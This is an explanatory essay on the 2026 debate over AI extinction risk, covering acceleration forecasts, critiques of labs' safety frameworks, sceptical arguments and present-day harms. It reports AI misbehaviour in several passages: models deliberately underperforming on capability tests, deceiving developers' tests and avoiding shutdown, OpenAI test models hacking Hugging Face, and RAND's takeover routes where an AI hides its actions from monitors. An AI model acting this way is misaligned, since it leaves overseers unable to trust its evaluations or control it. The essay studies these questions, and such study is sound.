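By November, Christiano had raised the estimated chance of a sustained acceleration from one half to about two thirds, while warning that the data deserved little confidence, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). Two developments seemed especially alarming. Christiano estimated that AI had made more progress in mathematics during October than in the previous ten years. AI had also gone from acceptably completing under 2 percent of the freelance jobs in a test to around 40 percent in a year, and those jobs take a person about ten hours. The change of tone carries some weight because Christiano had long expected AI to advance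 fairly gradually and people to make it safe, as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) noted.

Hubinger bases his estimate more simply on the lack of a plan for aligning superintelligence. The figure is his personal view, not Anthropic's, as Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* pointed out. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, told the BBC that 10 percent seemed "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor. His agreement adds a second informed opinion but no new measurement.

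### How strong the evidence of acceleration is

The AI Futures Project predicts what AI will be able to do. Its predictions imply catastrophe only with further assumptions, which Lifland and colleagues defend separately. They argue that companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their best researchers, that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous, and that China could probably steal the recipe for training such an AI. They therefore call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

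Their main evidence is a report that METR published on November 5, after four of its researchers had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused around 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 percent. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought that Anthropic had probably passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

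The group then projected the trend forward in several ways to estimate when an AI could replace the best researchers. Extending Anthropic's chart of how much research work AI does gave late 2027, and extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gave the middle of 2028. The group's full model, restricted to simulated futures that matched METR's figure, gave February 2027. These methods roughly agree on the date, but they all assume that a recent trend continues, and several use information from a single company.

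Outsiders cannot check the most important part of that information because Anthropic withheld it as commercially sensitive, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Later in November, OpenAI published richer data about its own research and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. Critics also question whether test scores predict useful work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the length of real research tasks AI can complete at OpenAI with 80 percent reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario projected.

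The group's dates have also moved a long way in both directions. AI 2027 placed superintelligence in 2027. At the end of December 2025 the group's revised model put it around 2034, as The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported. Less than a year later the group was back to expecting the decisive step in 2027. It is sensible to revise a forecast when new evidence arrives, but after swings this large, the next report could move the date again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of an AI that can replace the best researchers in 2027 a little below one half, and worries that some people now treat a possibility as the expected outcome. thezvi still considers it realistic, though unlikely, that people will lose control of the future that year. If prevention takes years, even that smaller probability supports starting now.

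### The charge that the frameworks are overconfident

Collman and colleagues think extinction-level disasters are very likely, but their criticism of AI companies' frameworks does not depend on that. They reviewed the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and compared managing AI risk to crossing a minefield. A careful person avoids the mines they can detect, improves the detector, and allows for mines that the detector still misses. They found that most companies attempted the first, some made progress on the second, and almost none did the third.

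Collman and colleagues found that Anthropic's March 2025 policy named highly persuasive AI as a danger but made no commitments about it. Anthropic left it out because nobody understood the danger well enough, but that is no reason to think the danger is small. Anthropic had also promised to make a compelling case that it had left out no threat model with substantial risk.

They also doubt that thresholds can catch every dangerous model. Google DeepMind looks for the minimum abilities a model would need to cause a given harm, but there may be no single minimum. A model might be able to help someone engineer a pathogen if it had practical knowledge of biology, a general talent for learning new skills, or a talent for planning and delegating a long project. A test of biology knowledge would miss a model that had only one of the other abilities. A capable model might also deliberately underperform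 on a test, and a company that sees a low score cannot easily tell this from real inability.

Collman and colleagues want each company to publish its estimate of the total risk, including risk from dangers it has not identified, along with how reliable it thinks its safeguards are and how much remaining risk it will accept. They note that NASA often publishes its estimated chance of a catastrophic failure and the level at which it would halt.

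Some of this criticism is out of date, since the policies they reviewed date from December 2023 to March 2025. OpenAI now treats its tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, and Anthropic regularly rates the risk that remains. But Anthropic still gives those ratings in words, so the criticism about the lack of numbers still applies. The comparison with NASA is also imperfect, because its engineers can test an engine many times, while Christiano says there is nothing comparable for calculating the chance of a takeover. Collman and colleagues reply that a company should publish a number even if it is a guess, and revise it as it learns more. The guess might be badly wrong, but outsiders could dispute it.

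### Whether the warnings are marketing

The usual reply to critics such as Wendy Hall, who suspect that AI companies' extinction warnings are marketing, is that the warnings hurt the companies. A legislator can cite them as a reason to restrict the product, and an injured person's lawyer can quote them as proof that the company knew of the danger. According to CBS News, OpenAI disclosed in July that models it was testing had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and members of Congress responded with the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that would let Congress shut down AI models that threaten the public. That month, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing the most advanced AI development.

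However, the bill followed an actual incident, so it is better evidence of the consequences of disclosure than of prediction. A vague warning about future systems might bring publicity at little legal risk. But Collman and colleagues see a stronger incentive to play the danger down, and they expect companies to do so. In their view, an honest estimate of the total risk would frighten investors and lead politicians to ask whether these companies should exist at all.

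Safety organisations have interests too. Some raise money, and a sense of urgency helps them do it, though Gizmodo considered it cynical to stop at that explanation, according to Infobae. METR accepts no money from AI companies but depends on their cooperation for access, and one co-author of the November report declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, according to Mother Jones. METR says its updated rules would require a researcher in that position to withdraw.

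## The case that the scenarios are unrealistic

Few of the best-known sceptics think AI is harmless. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay in the Breakthrough Journal, is by two writers who have spent much of their careers disputing apocalyptic claims about climate change and nuclear power. They claim no special expertise in AI, and they accept that governments and criminals can do terrible damage with it. In the environmental debates, they learned to check every step between a danger and the predicted disaster, and the mathematics behind any precise-looking probability. They think many AI scenarios fail that check.

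### How many things have to go wrong

*Where Do YOU Get Off the Doom Train?* (Shapira, 2026) presents the argument for a high chance of doom as a train ride with eleven stops. At each stop, some people get off for a particular reason, such as thinking that AI will never be a physical threat or that developers will learn to control it as they go. Only someone who rejects all of these reasons concludes that the chance is high.

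Breaking a disaster scenario into a series of steps favours sceptics because the probabilities multiply. If a disaster requires ten independent steps, each with a 50 percent chance, its probability is about 0.1 percent. If each step has a 90 percent chance, it is about 35 percent. Two people can therefore disagree by less than a factor of two about each step and by a factor of more than 300 about the disaster. The way the steps are divided also affects the answer, because splitting one step into three gives a cautious reader three chances to assign a low probability.

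Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the steps are independent, and they probably aren't. An AI system that can fool its developers' tests is likely to be good at avoiding shutdown too. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to turn out easy or hard to control, and each step towards disaster has a 10 percent chance if it is easy and a 90 percent chance if it is hard. Each step still has a 50 percent chance overall. But the chance of all ten is now about 17 percent, because it is about 35 percent in the hard case and practically zero in the easy one.

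That 17 percent averages two very different futures and describes neither. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* makes a similar point about real forecasts. In it, Bates estimates the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent, but warns that averages mislead when the odds of each step are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Bates prefers to say that the true risk is more likely than not below 3 percent, though it could be much higher.

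There may also be more than one route to catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a typical route in six steps: a dangerous event, real-world effects, wide spread, a failure to intervene, civilisation-wide catastrophe and a failure to recover. Sienicki and Sienicki agree with sceptics that evidence for one transition between steps does not support the whole route. But blocking a transition makes only that route safer. AI systems with the wrong goals, people who use AI to do harm, careless organisations and competitive pressure can each start a different route, and some routes skip the early steps. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore decline to multiply the steps into a single formula, and they give no probability of extinction.

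Many warnings are less detailed than this. Jacob Coxon conceded in September that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to the Los Angeles Times. Guerrero-Saade dismissed the arguments as "sci-fi" and thinks they appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking". A defender of Coxon could reply that a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. But the comparison assumes that an AI system is far more capable than people and has goals that conflict with theirs. Both assumptions are disputed, so the comparison cannot persuade anyone who rejects either.

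### Killing everyone is harder than killing millions

Sienicki and Sienicki separate severe but recoverable harm from three permanent outcomes. In extinction, no humans remain. In irreversible collapse, people may survive but permanently lose the ability to rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may live comfortably but can never regain influence over the future. Evidence for severe harm is much weaker evidence for any of these permanent outcomes.

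The RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its Cold War work on preventing nuclear catastrophe, examined only the risk of extinction in its 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

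| Route | Main obstacle | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000 or so warheads are too few to hit everyone or to irradiate all farmland | Cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive |
| Engineered disease | A germ that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species | Plausible with several germs, if the AI could also reach communities that isolate themselves |
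| Extreme heating of the climate | Carbon dioxide would not be enough, so the AI would need a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases | Plausible, if the AI could hide the production from international monitors |

The team concluded that to carry out any of these plans, an AI would have to aim at extinction, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep working after society had collapsed. Vermeer called the scenarios "immensely challenging" and said none could happen by accident, but considered it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four properties, perhaps without meaning to.

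Some of RAND's reassuring findings depend on present conditions. According to the Los Angeles Times, the report found that strict safeguards in command systems currently prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons. A government could change that by giving AI a role in launch decisions. The report's biological attack scenario also involved people, not autonomous AI, carrying out the attack.

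The Breakthrough Journal essay also attacks RAND's reasoning. It asks why an AI able to secretly take over enough industry to heat the planet could not also make more warheads. Its larger complaint is that extinction is the wrong standard. A nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions would be unthinkable even if the species survived, and the essay argues that the fixation on extinction has drawn attention away from dangers of that size.

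The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* disputes the assumption that an AI would have to overcome human resistance while carrying out its plan. If people had already lost control permanently, the AI could take as long as it needed, or force one part of the population to kill another. Past genocides have shown that this is possible without advanced technology. The obstacles RAND identified would then slow the killing but not prevent it. This reply depends on the AI first gaining lasting control, though, and RAND did not study how likely that is. RAND's result also has little bearing on the takeover that Paul Christiano fears, which would be terrible even if everyone lived.

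### Materials, factories and institutions

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and Sayash Kapoor set out the most developed sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to be as transformative as electricity or the industrial revolution and assume that its capabilities will keep growing. But they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that people can stop capable systems from gaining much power.

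They also think that the effects of AI will take decades, because people have to turn a new method into products and then change how they work. Electricity did little for productivity for almost forty years after Thomas Edison's first power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around it. Organisations that do dangerous work move even more slowly. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Such failures make hospitals cautious, and regulators enforce that caution.

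Narayanan and Kapoor think this caution would also filter out badly behaved systems. If a robot sent to fetch paper clips "as quickly as possible" stole them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. A system that behaved well in trials and badly afterwards would escape this filter, but they consider such deception an engineering problem, which developers can solve partly by examining a system's internals and partly by using AI to detect it. Collman and colleagues are less confident, because a company may not be able to tell whether a system can't do a task or is deliberately underperforming.

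Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences against human attackers outside the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the request comes from a marketer or a fraudster, but the recipient's email filter can look for signs of fraud. They think the best time to stop a biological weapon is when someone tries to buy the materials. An attacker with excellent instructions still needs equipment and ingredients, and restrictions on those work whether the instructions came from a chatbot or a library.

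Opponents of this view reply that institutions restrain people who follow rules, such as hospital staff who wait for evidence before adopting a tool, but criminals don't need a regulator's approval. Slow adoption could even help attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on defenders using AI to find and fix their own weaknesses, and if hospitals and water companies take decades to adopt it, their defences will improve slowly while attackers start at once. This reply is strongest for cyberattacks, which need little besides software, and weakest for biological weapons, where the attacker still has to do physical work.

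AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. Another reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but argues that it does not follow that AI is like earlier technologies. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still predicted that AI's effects, good and bad, would take decades because "so many things" have to go right. That is a better reason to expect slow benefits than slow harms, since a useful product has to work reliably and an attack may have to work only once.

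The scope of *AI as Normal Technology* also limits how much it counts against worst-case scenarios. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the median outcome, the middle of the range they consider possible, and they leave out military AI. Someone who expects the future they describe could still think there is a 5 percent chance of disaster.

### Why such attacks have been rare

Broad and Metz (2026), in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process*, offer anthrax as an example of a danger that never materialised. They write that scientists have long known that one gallon of it, "suitably distributed", could end human life. Several hostile states probably have it, but none has tried this, partly because the victim would retaliate. The example also illustrates the physical obstacles, since nobody can deliver a lethal dose to every person on Earth.

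The threat of retaliation deters governments that want to survive, but it works less well on terrorists who expect to die and may not work at all on an AI system. The period without attacks began long before AI, but it is good evidence only against frequent attacks. If the chance of an attack were 1 percent a year, there would still be about a 60 percent chance of going fifty years without one. How much AI now helps attackers is a separate question.

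Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz that "we are very far away" from an AI that could escape a laboratory and kill millions. He worries much more about an escaped virus. That comparison is reasonable for autonomous AI, but it leaves out the case where a person uses AI to make the virus.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think rare risks should be neglected. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, published in 2026 in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they point out that experts warned in 2019 of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person a year. Governments did not prepare before COVID-19, and afterwards they funded only a fraction of what was needed.

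The two think that cybersecurity is in a worse state because its practitioners have no habit of modelling extreme events. They therefore disagree with the experts who called Dario Amodei's warning of AI agents taking over the internet far-fetched. They find its wording somewhat exaggerated but consider the event "not obviously outside the realm of possibility". They still think the warnings of extinction are sincere but wrong. Sceptics are therefore far from united, and a person can reject the extinction warnings entirely and still want large sums spent on preventing a catastrophe.

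### Probabilities with no method behind them

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor made their fullest case against estimates such as Hubinger's 10 percent in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. A forecaster can justify a probability using past cases, as a car insurer does, or a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they calculate the risk of a large asteroid impact from thousands of small ones. AI extinction has no comparable past cases and no such theory. That leaves personal judgement, which differs enormously from person to person.

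In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spend months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median forecaster gave 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more.

A good record on ordinary questions does not show whose estimate of extinction risk to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a number below 1 percent. That forecaster rates a one-in-a-million event 10,000 times likelier than it is. Under a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead. The same method gives an infinite penalty for calling an event impossible if it then happens,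 so cautious forecasters have a reason to give higher numbers, although nobody would be left to apply the penalty after an extinction.

Skeptics also suspect that people who already fear AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company and was at Oxford when many of these fears took shape there, told Broad and Metz that too many thinkers interpret every event through a story more than a decade old. These biases may explain why risk estimates inside the field are high, but they don't show that the estimates are wrong. Outsiders who have never worked with the most advanced systems may be biased in the other direction.

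You also can't always tell from a single probability how little a forecaster knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. One in three is a sensible guess for the chance of rolling a star, but the die could have anywhere from one to four stars. Lohn would have experts divide their confidence between disaster, no disaster and ignorance. An expert with strong evidence that disaster is unlikely might put 25 percent on disaster and 75 percent on no disaster. An expert with almost no evidence might put 0.1 percent on disaster, 0.3 percent on no disaster and 99.6 percent on ignorance. Both would give a 25 percent probability of disaster, because the ratio of disaster to no disaster is the same.

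But poor estimates don't prove that the risk is low. Anyone who rejects Hubinger's 10 percent because it lacks a method should also reject a confident 0.001 percent. Governments still have to decide what to do, and a government that does nothing acts as if the risk were small. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that states should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer measures that help whether or not the fears are justified, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers.

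Their 2025 essay calls catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the matter. They give the asteroid YR4 as another example. In early 2025 astronomers put the chance of it hitting Earth in 2032 at about 2 percent, and they resolved the question by continuing to observe it. The example is therefore a weak argument for giving speculative risks a low priority.

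Narayanan and Kapoor republished their critique in 2026 as AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, and judged the new estimates no more rigorous than the old ones. A project described by Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, tries to make forecasts easier to check. AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause disasters of various sizes, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. Comparing the forecasts for smaller disasters with events may show something about the reliability of the forecasts for larger ones. So far the forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. These figures are lower than many of the warnings, but they still rest on judgement, and a chance close to 5 percent of losing a billion people would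 be alarming.

### What sceptics said AI could not do

Some sceptical arguments depended on what AI could not yet do, and several are now out of date. In 2025 Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* described language models as showing "no signs" of the exponential improvement of 2022 and 2023, and cited the modest gains of OpenAI's GPT-4.5. AI's large gains in freelance work and METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic have since contradicted that. Shapira's list of sceptical arguments still includes the claims, no longer true, that performance has stalled at GPT-4.5 and that AI cannot reliably do simple arithmetic.

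Even before 2025, critics cited failures that later models overcame. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander recalls that critics in 2022 pointed to a model that could not add one trophy to two, and that Pinker, a psychologist, pointed in 2023 to models that could not work out that someone alive in the morning and evening was alive in the afternoon. An unreleased OpenAI model has now solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Alexander expects progress to level off eventually but sees no good reason to think it will do so just below human ability.

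Brookings also reported that many researchers doubted that predicting the next word would ever lead to artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at nearly all kinds of mental work. Recent progress has weakened that doubt but has not settled the question. Sceptical claims about laboratories, warheads and supply chains are stronger, because a model does not obtain any of these by getting better at mathematics.

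*AI as Normal Technology* has a mixed record. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that professionals typically gained only modest benefits from AI. If METR's estimate is right, that is no longer true of AI companies' own work, though Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that software is where adoption is easiest. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting elections and similar events. Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of skilled forecasters, is part of the project that Harford describes, so AI forecasters are evidently good enough to consult. His involvement does not show that they beat the best human teams, and the prediction remains open.

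## The case that harmful human use is more pressing

Some critics of AI companies care less about the odds of a catastrophe than about the harm people already do with AI. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, doesn't guess whether Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk believe their own warnings. Either way, Lennard argues, talk of existential risk is a convenient way for them to avoid addressing the harms AI already causes, such as in war.

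### Why present victims come first

Meredith Whittaker is president of the Signal Foundation, which runs the messaging app Signal. She believes that people have misunderstood the risks of AI and that the danger lies in careless use (Mohan, *Executiva que comanda o Signal contesta previsões de 'apocalipse de IA'*, 2026). *Meredith Whittaker* (El Mostrador, 2026) gives an example she took from CNN. A chatbot used by American intelligence staff allegedly invented information about a Chinese ship carrying nuclear material, and the United States prepared a military response. In this account, the danger came from people trusting a false answer rather than from a chatbot pursuing a hidden goal, and the result might have been a clash between two nuclear powers. Careless use could therefore cause a catastrophe as well as everyday harms.

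Whittaker also objects that the debate focuses on protecting the wrong people. Doug Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* summarises a Slate interview in which Whittaker contrasted the harm that marginalised people suffer now with the harm that very powerful people might suffer one day. A worker whom an automated system rejects for a job cannot wait for researchers to settle how a superintelligence would behave. People who would prioritise the worst case can rightly answer that extinction would kill the worker too, but that does not help the worker this year.

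People who like AI can hold this position too. Franzen (2026), a technology journalist who has been a fan of generative AI since first trying ChatGPT, argues in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it. If such an AI did attack, Franzen adds, people would have equally powerful systems on their side. Franzen sees a much higher risk that people will train AI systems and send them on destructive missions against other people.

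Franzen's claim about people does not depend on any theory of what an AI would want. People have hurt one another with new tools throughout history, and some already do so with AI. But Franzen's reassurance about AI itself is weak. Great ability does not guarantee any concern for people, as Nick Bostrom's paper clip thought experiment illustrates. Friendly systems could defend people only if developers had learned to align AI that strong, and Evan Hubinger says Anthropic does not yet have a plan for that.

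### Systems that obey and systems that fail

The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* warns about AI that is "fully obedient to its human masters". In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the magazine +972 that the Israeli army had used an AI tool, Lavender, to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. Another system, Where's Daddy?, tracked those people so that the army could bomb them once they entered their family homes. If Abraham's account is right, both systems did what their operators wanted. Aligning an AI system with its operators' intentions would not have protected those families and might have made the attacks more efficient.

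The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who won a 2026 Right Livelihood Award for work on the harms and hype around AI, makes almost the opposite complaint. According to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accuses the industry's leaders of marketing their products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems".

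The two complaints need different remedies. Testing and lawsuits can deal with a product that fails. They do little about a targeting system that works, because greater accuracy only makes it easier to kill everyone on a list that should never have existed. For such cases, The Nation calls on governments to punish people who commit war crimes with AI, and also to nationalise AI companies.

It is often hard to tell whether a system or its users failed. Whittaker links an American missile strike on a school in Iran this year to Maven, a system that helps the military find targets, and to outdated intelligence that marked the school as a military site. El Mostrador reports that Palantir, which took over the Maven contract from Google, replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault and that it was not responsible for the underlying data. Louis Mosley, Palantir's head for the UK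 and Europe, has said that a person always makes the final decision. By late October, the American military had not published the findings of its investigation.

Whittaker, who worked at Google when it held that contract, objected in 2017 that Maven would shorten the time between a machine marking a target and a person deciding to fire. An officer who reviews ten targets in an eight-hour shift has 48 minutes for each. If software supplies a hundred targets, the officer has less than five minutes for each. A person still makes every decision, as Mosley says, but is much less likely to notice that a building is a school.

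### Who controls the technology

Whittaker is also concerned about who owns AI. In a 2023 interview in futurezone's *Eine KI, die die Menschheit ausrottet*, she said that only a few large companies have enough computing power and data to build advanced language models, and that their pursuit of profit often conflicts with the public interest and democratic decisions. She also holds that AI "requires the surveillance business model", since it depends on huge amounts of data about people. Maruccia's *AI is a surveillance technology, says Signal boss* reports her further point that companies sell AI surveillance to employers, governments and border authorities, which use its predictions to decide what other people may have or do.

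Gebru's version of this concern is about regulation. President Trump and leading technology executives signed voluntary safety standards two days before her interview in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026). Gebru said the executives were lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it.

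David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, makes the same charge against Anthropic, according to The Nation. But he means that big companies use fear to win regulations that would shut out their competitors, whereas Gebru thinks they want to escape the law. Evidence that companies lobby on AI safety therefore cannot confirm both accounts. To judge between them, one would have to look at which rules the companies ask for.

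Gebru also objects to treating AI mainly as a matter of national security. Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reports her concern that this takes decisions about AI out of public debate. A handful of companies and agencies could then decide how everyone else lives with AI without seizing a government or closing any court or parliament.

### Whether better human conduct would be enough

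Talk of AI acting on its own can hide the people responsible for what it does. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* calls superintelligent AI "the ultimate accountability sink", something people can blame instead of one another. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, gives the example of the OpenAI models that hacked the company Hugging Face during a test. News reports widely described a model that had "gone rogue", but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet.

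*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs an "Argument from Human Frailty". Its premise is that AI can threaten humanity's survival only if people are also reckless, unwise or malicious, so reducing those failings would reduce the threat. The conclusion is that society, which has good reasons to reduce them anyway, need not spend much on studying scenarios in which AI takes over.

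Swoboda and colleagues, mostly philosophers, agree that dealing with familiar human failings would lower many serious risks. But they think people may still need to study AI takeovers to learn which failings matter most. In OpenAI's case, engineers deciding how strictly to isolate a test need to know what a capable model would do with a gap.

They also question the first premise. Several research groups could each act sensibly and still create a danger when someone combines their results. A defender of the premise could call this a failure of coordination, and so a human failing. But that definition makes every harm from technology a human failing, so the advice to reduce human failings no longer helps anyone decide what to do. Finally, people may not be able to improve enough in time, and with a superintelligence they might get only one chance.

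### What the frameworks leave out

Until April 2025, OpenAI tested its models before release for their ability to persuade and manipulate people, for example to swing an election. It then removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that the company planned to rely instead on its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and to watch for violations after release. OpenAI had promised not to release any model that it rated above "medium" risk, so before the change, a high rating for persuasion would have been enough to stop a release.

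An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI defended the decision to downgrade persuasion as a risk, telling Goldman and Kahn that manipulation is difficult to test for before release and that the risk is vaguer than that of AI helping with a weapon or a cyberattack. Persuasion can also do good, as when chatbots lead people to question conspiracy theories. Oren Etzioni, who thinks a deadly escape by an AI system is very far off, still called the downgrade a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, objected that persuasion might be "existentially dangerous" to individuals, such as children or people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might stop tracking risks just as their systems came close to posing them.

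If a danger is hard to test for in advance, monitoring how people use the model makes sense. But monitoring detects a campaign only after it has started, and a company can see what its own users type but not what happens to the text afterwards.

Developers' policies differ on manipulation but are alike on surveillance.

| Document | Manipulation of people | Surveillance of people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No category since April 2025; left to terms of service and monitoring | No category |
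| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Included, with an exploratory approach | No category |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No threshold; left to usage rules | No threshold; left to usage rules |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Has a threshold | No threshold |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | One of four risks that signatories must assess | Not one of the four |

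Google DeepMind added its threshold in September 2025 for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The EU code explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. According to Goldman and Kahn, some Members of the European Parliament complained that a draft had made testing for disinformation and harm to democracy voluntary. The final version, from July 2025, grouped harmful manipulation with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. European rules are therefore a likely reason why OpenAI covers manipulation in its legal compliance framework but not in its main one.

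Even a framework that covers manipulation offers few safeguards against harmful use by a customer acting within the law. Filters, account checks and protection against theft are designed to stop outsiders who break the rules. A government agency with a contract has a valid account, and its use may be legal. A company's usage rules can forbid what the law allows, but the company can change them, and it may not want to lose the customer.

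A company that refuses a contract may only move the work elsewhere. Thousands of Google employees opposed the Maven contract, and Google gave it up, but the project continued at Palantir. Anthropic describes the same difficulty when it distinguishes marginal from absolute risk.

### The distraction argument

Many of these critics also say that warnings of extinction make present harms worse by drawing attention, money and regulation away from them. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 *Nature*'s editors called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. Lennard finds the timing of the 2026 warnings suspicious because they came as Americans of different political views were turning against data centres and New York was banning AI in classrooms. In *Prospect*, Ball reports the linguist Emily Bender's complaint that the news treats industry insiders as the experts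 and either ignores critics or labels them sceptics.

Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, allows companies to steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. The second is that anything with these effects distracts people from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is real, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

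People who consider harmful human use more pressing accept that investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear does. Executives were influential long before this debate, and those in tobacco and energy usually used their influence to downplay risks. Proponents of this view also point to California, where in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

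The paper's evidence about what companies say is weaker. It cites Google's public regret over biased pictures from its Gemini model, but a company can apologise for an embarrassing product and still prefer legislators to discuss the distant future. The California example is also out of date, because the state later passed SB 53, which concerns catastrophic risk. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, though that is no reason to reject the reasoning.

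Swoboda and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the second premise, which assumes that the amount of attention and money is fixed. They argue that worry about one danger may lead people to take others seriously. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that this is what generally happens and that distraction is the exception. Swoboda and colleagues still accept that some concerns compete, since someone worried about bias might want developers to spend their effort on cleaning training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

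The case for putting present harms first does not depend on whether warnings of extinction have drawn officials away from other work, because fraud victims have just as strong a claim to help either way.

### What headlines do to people's worries

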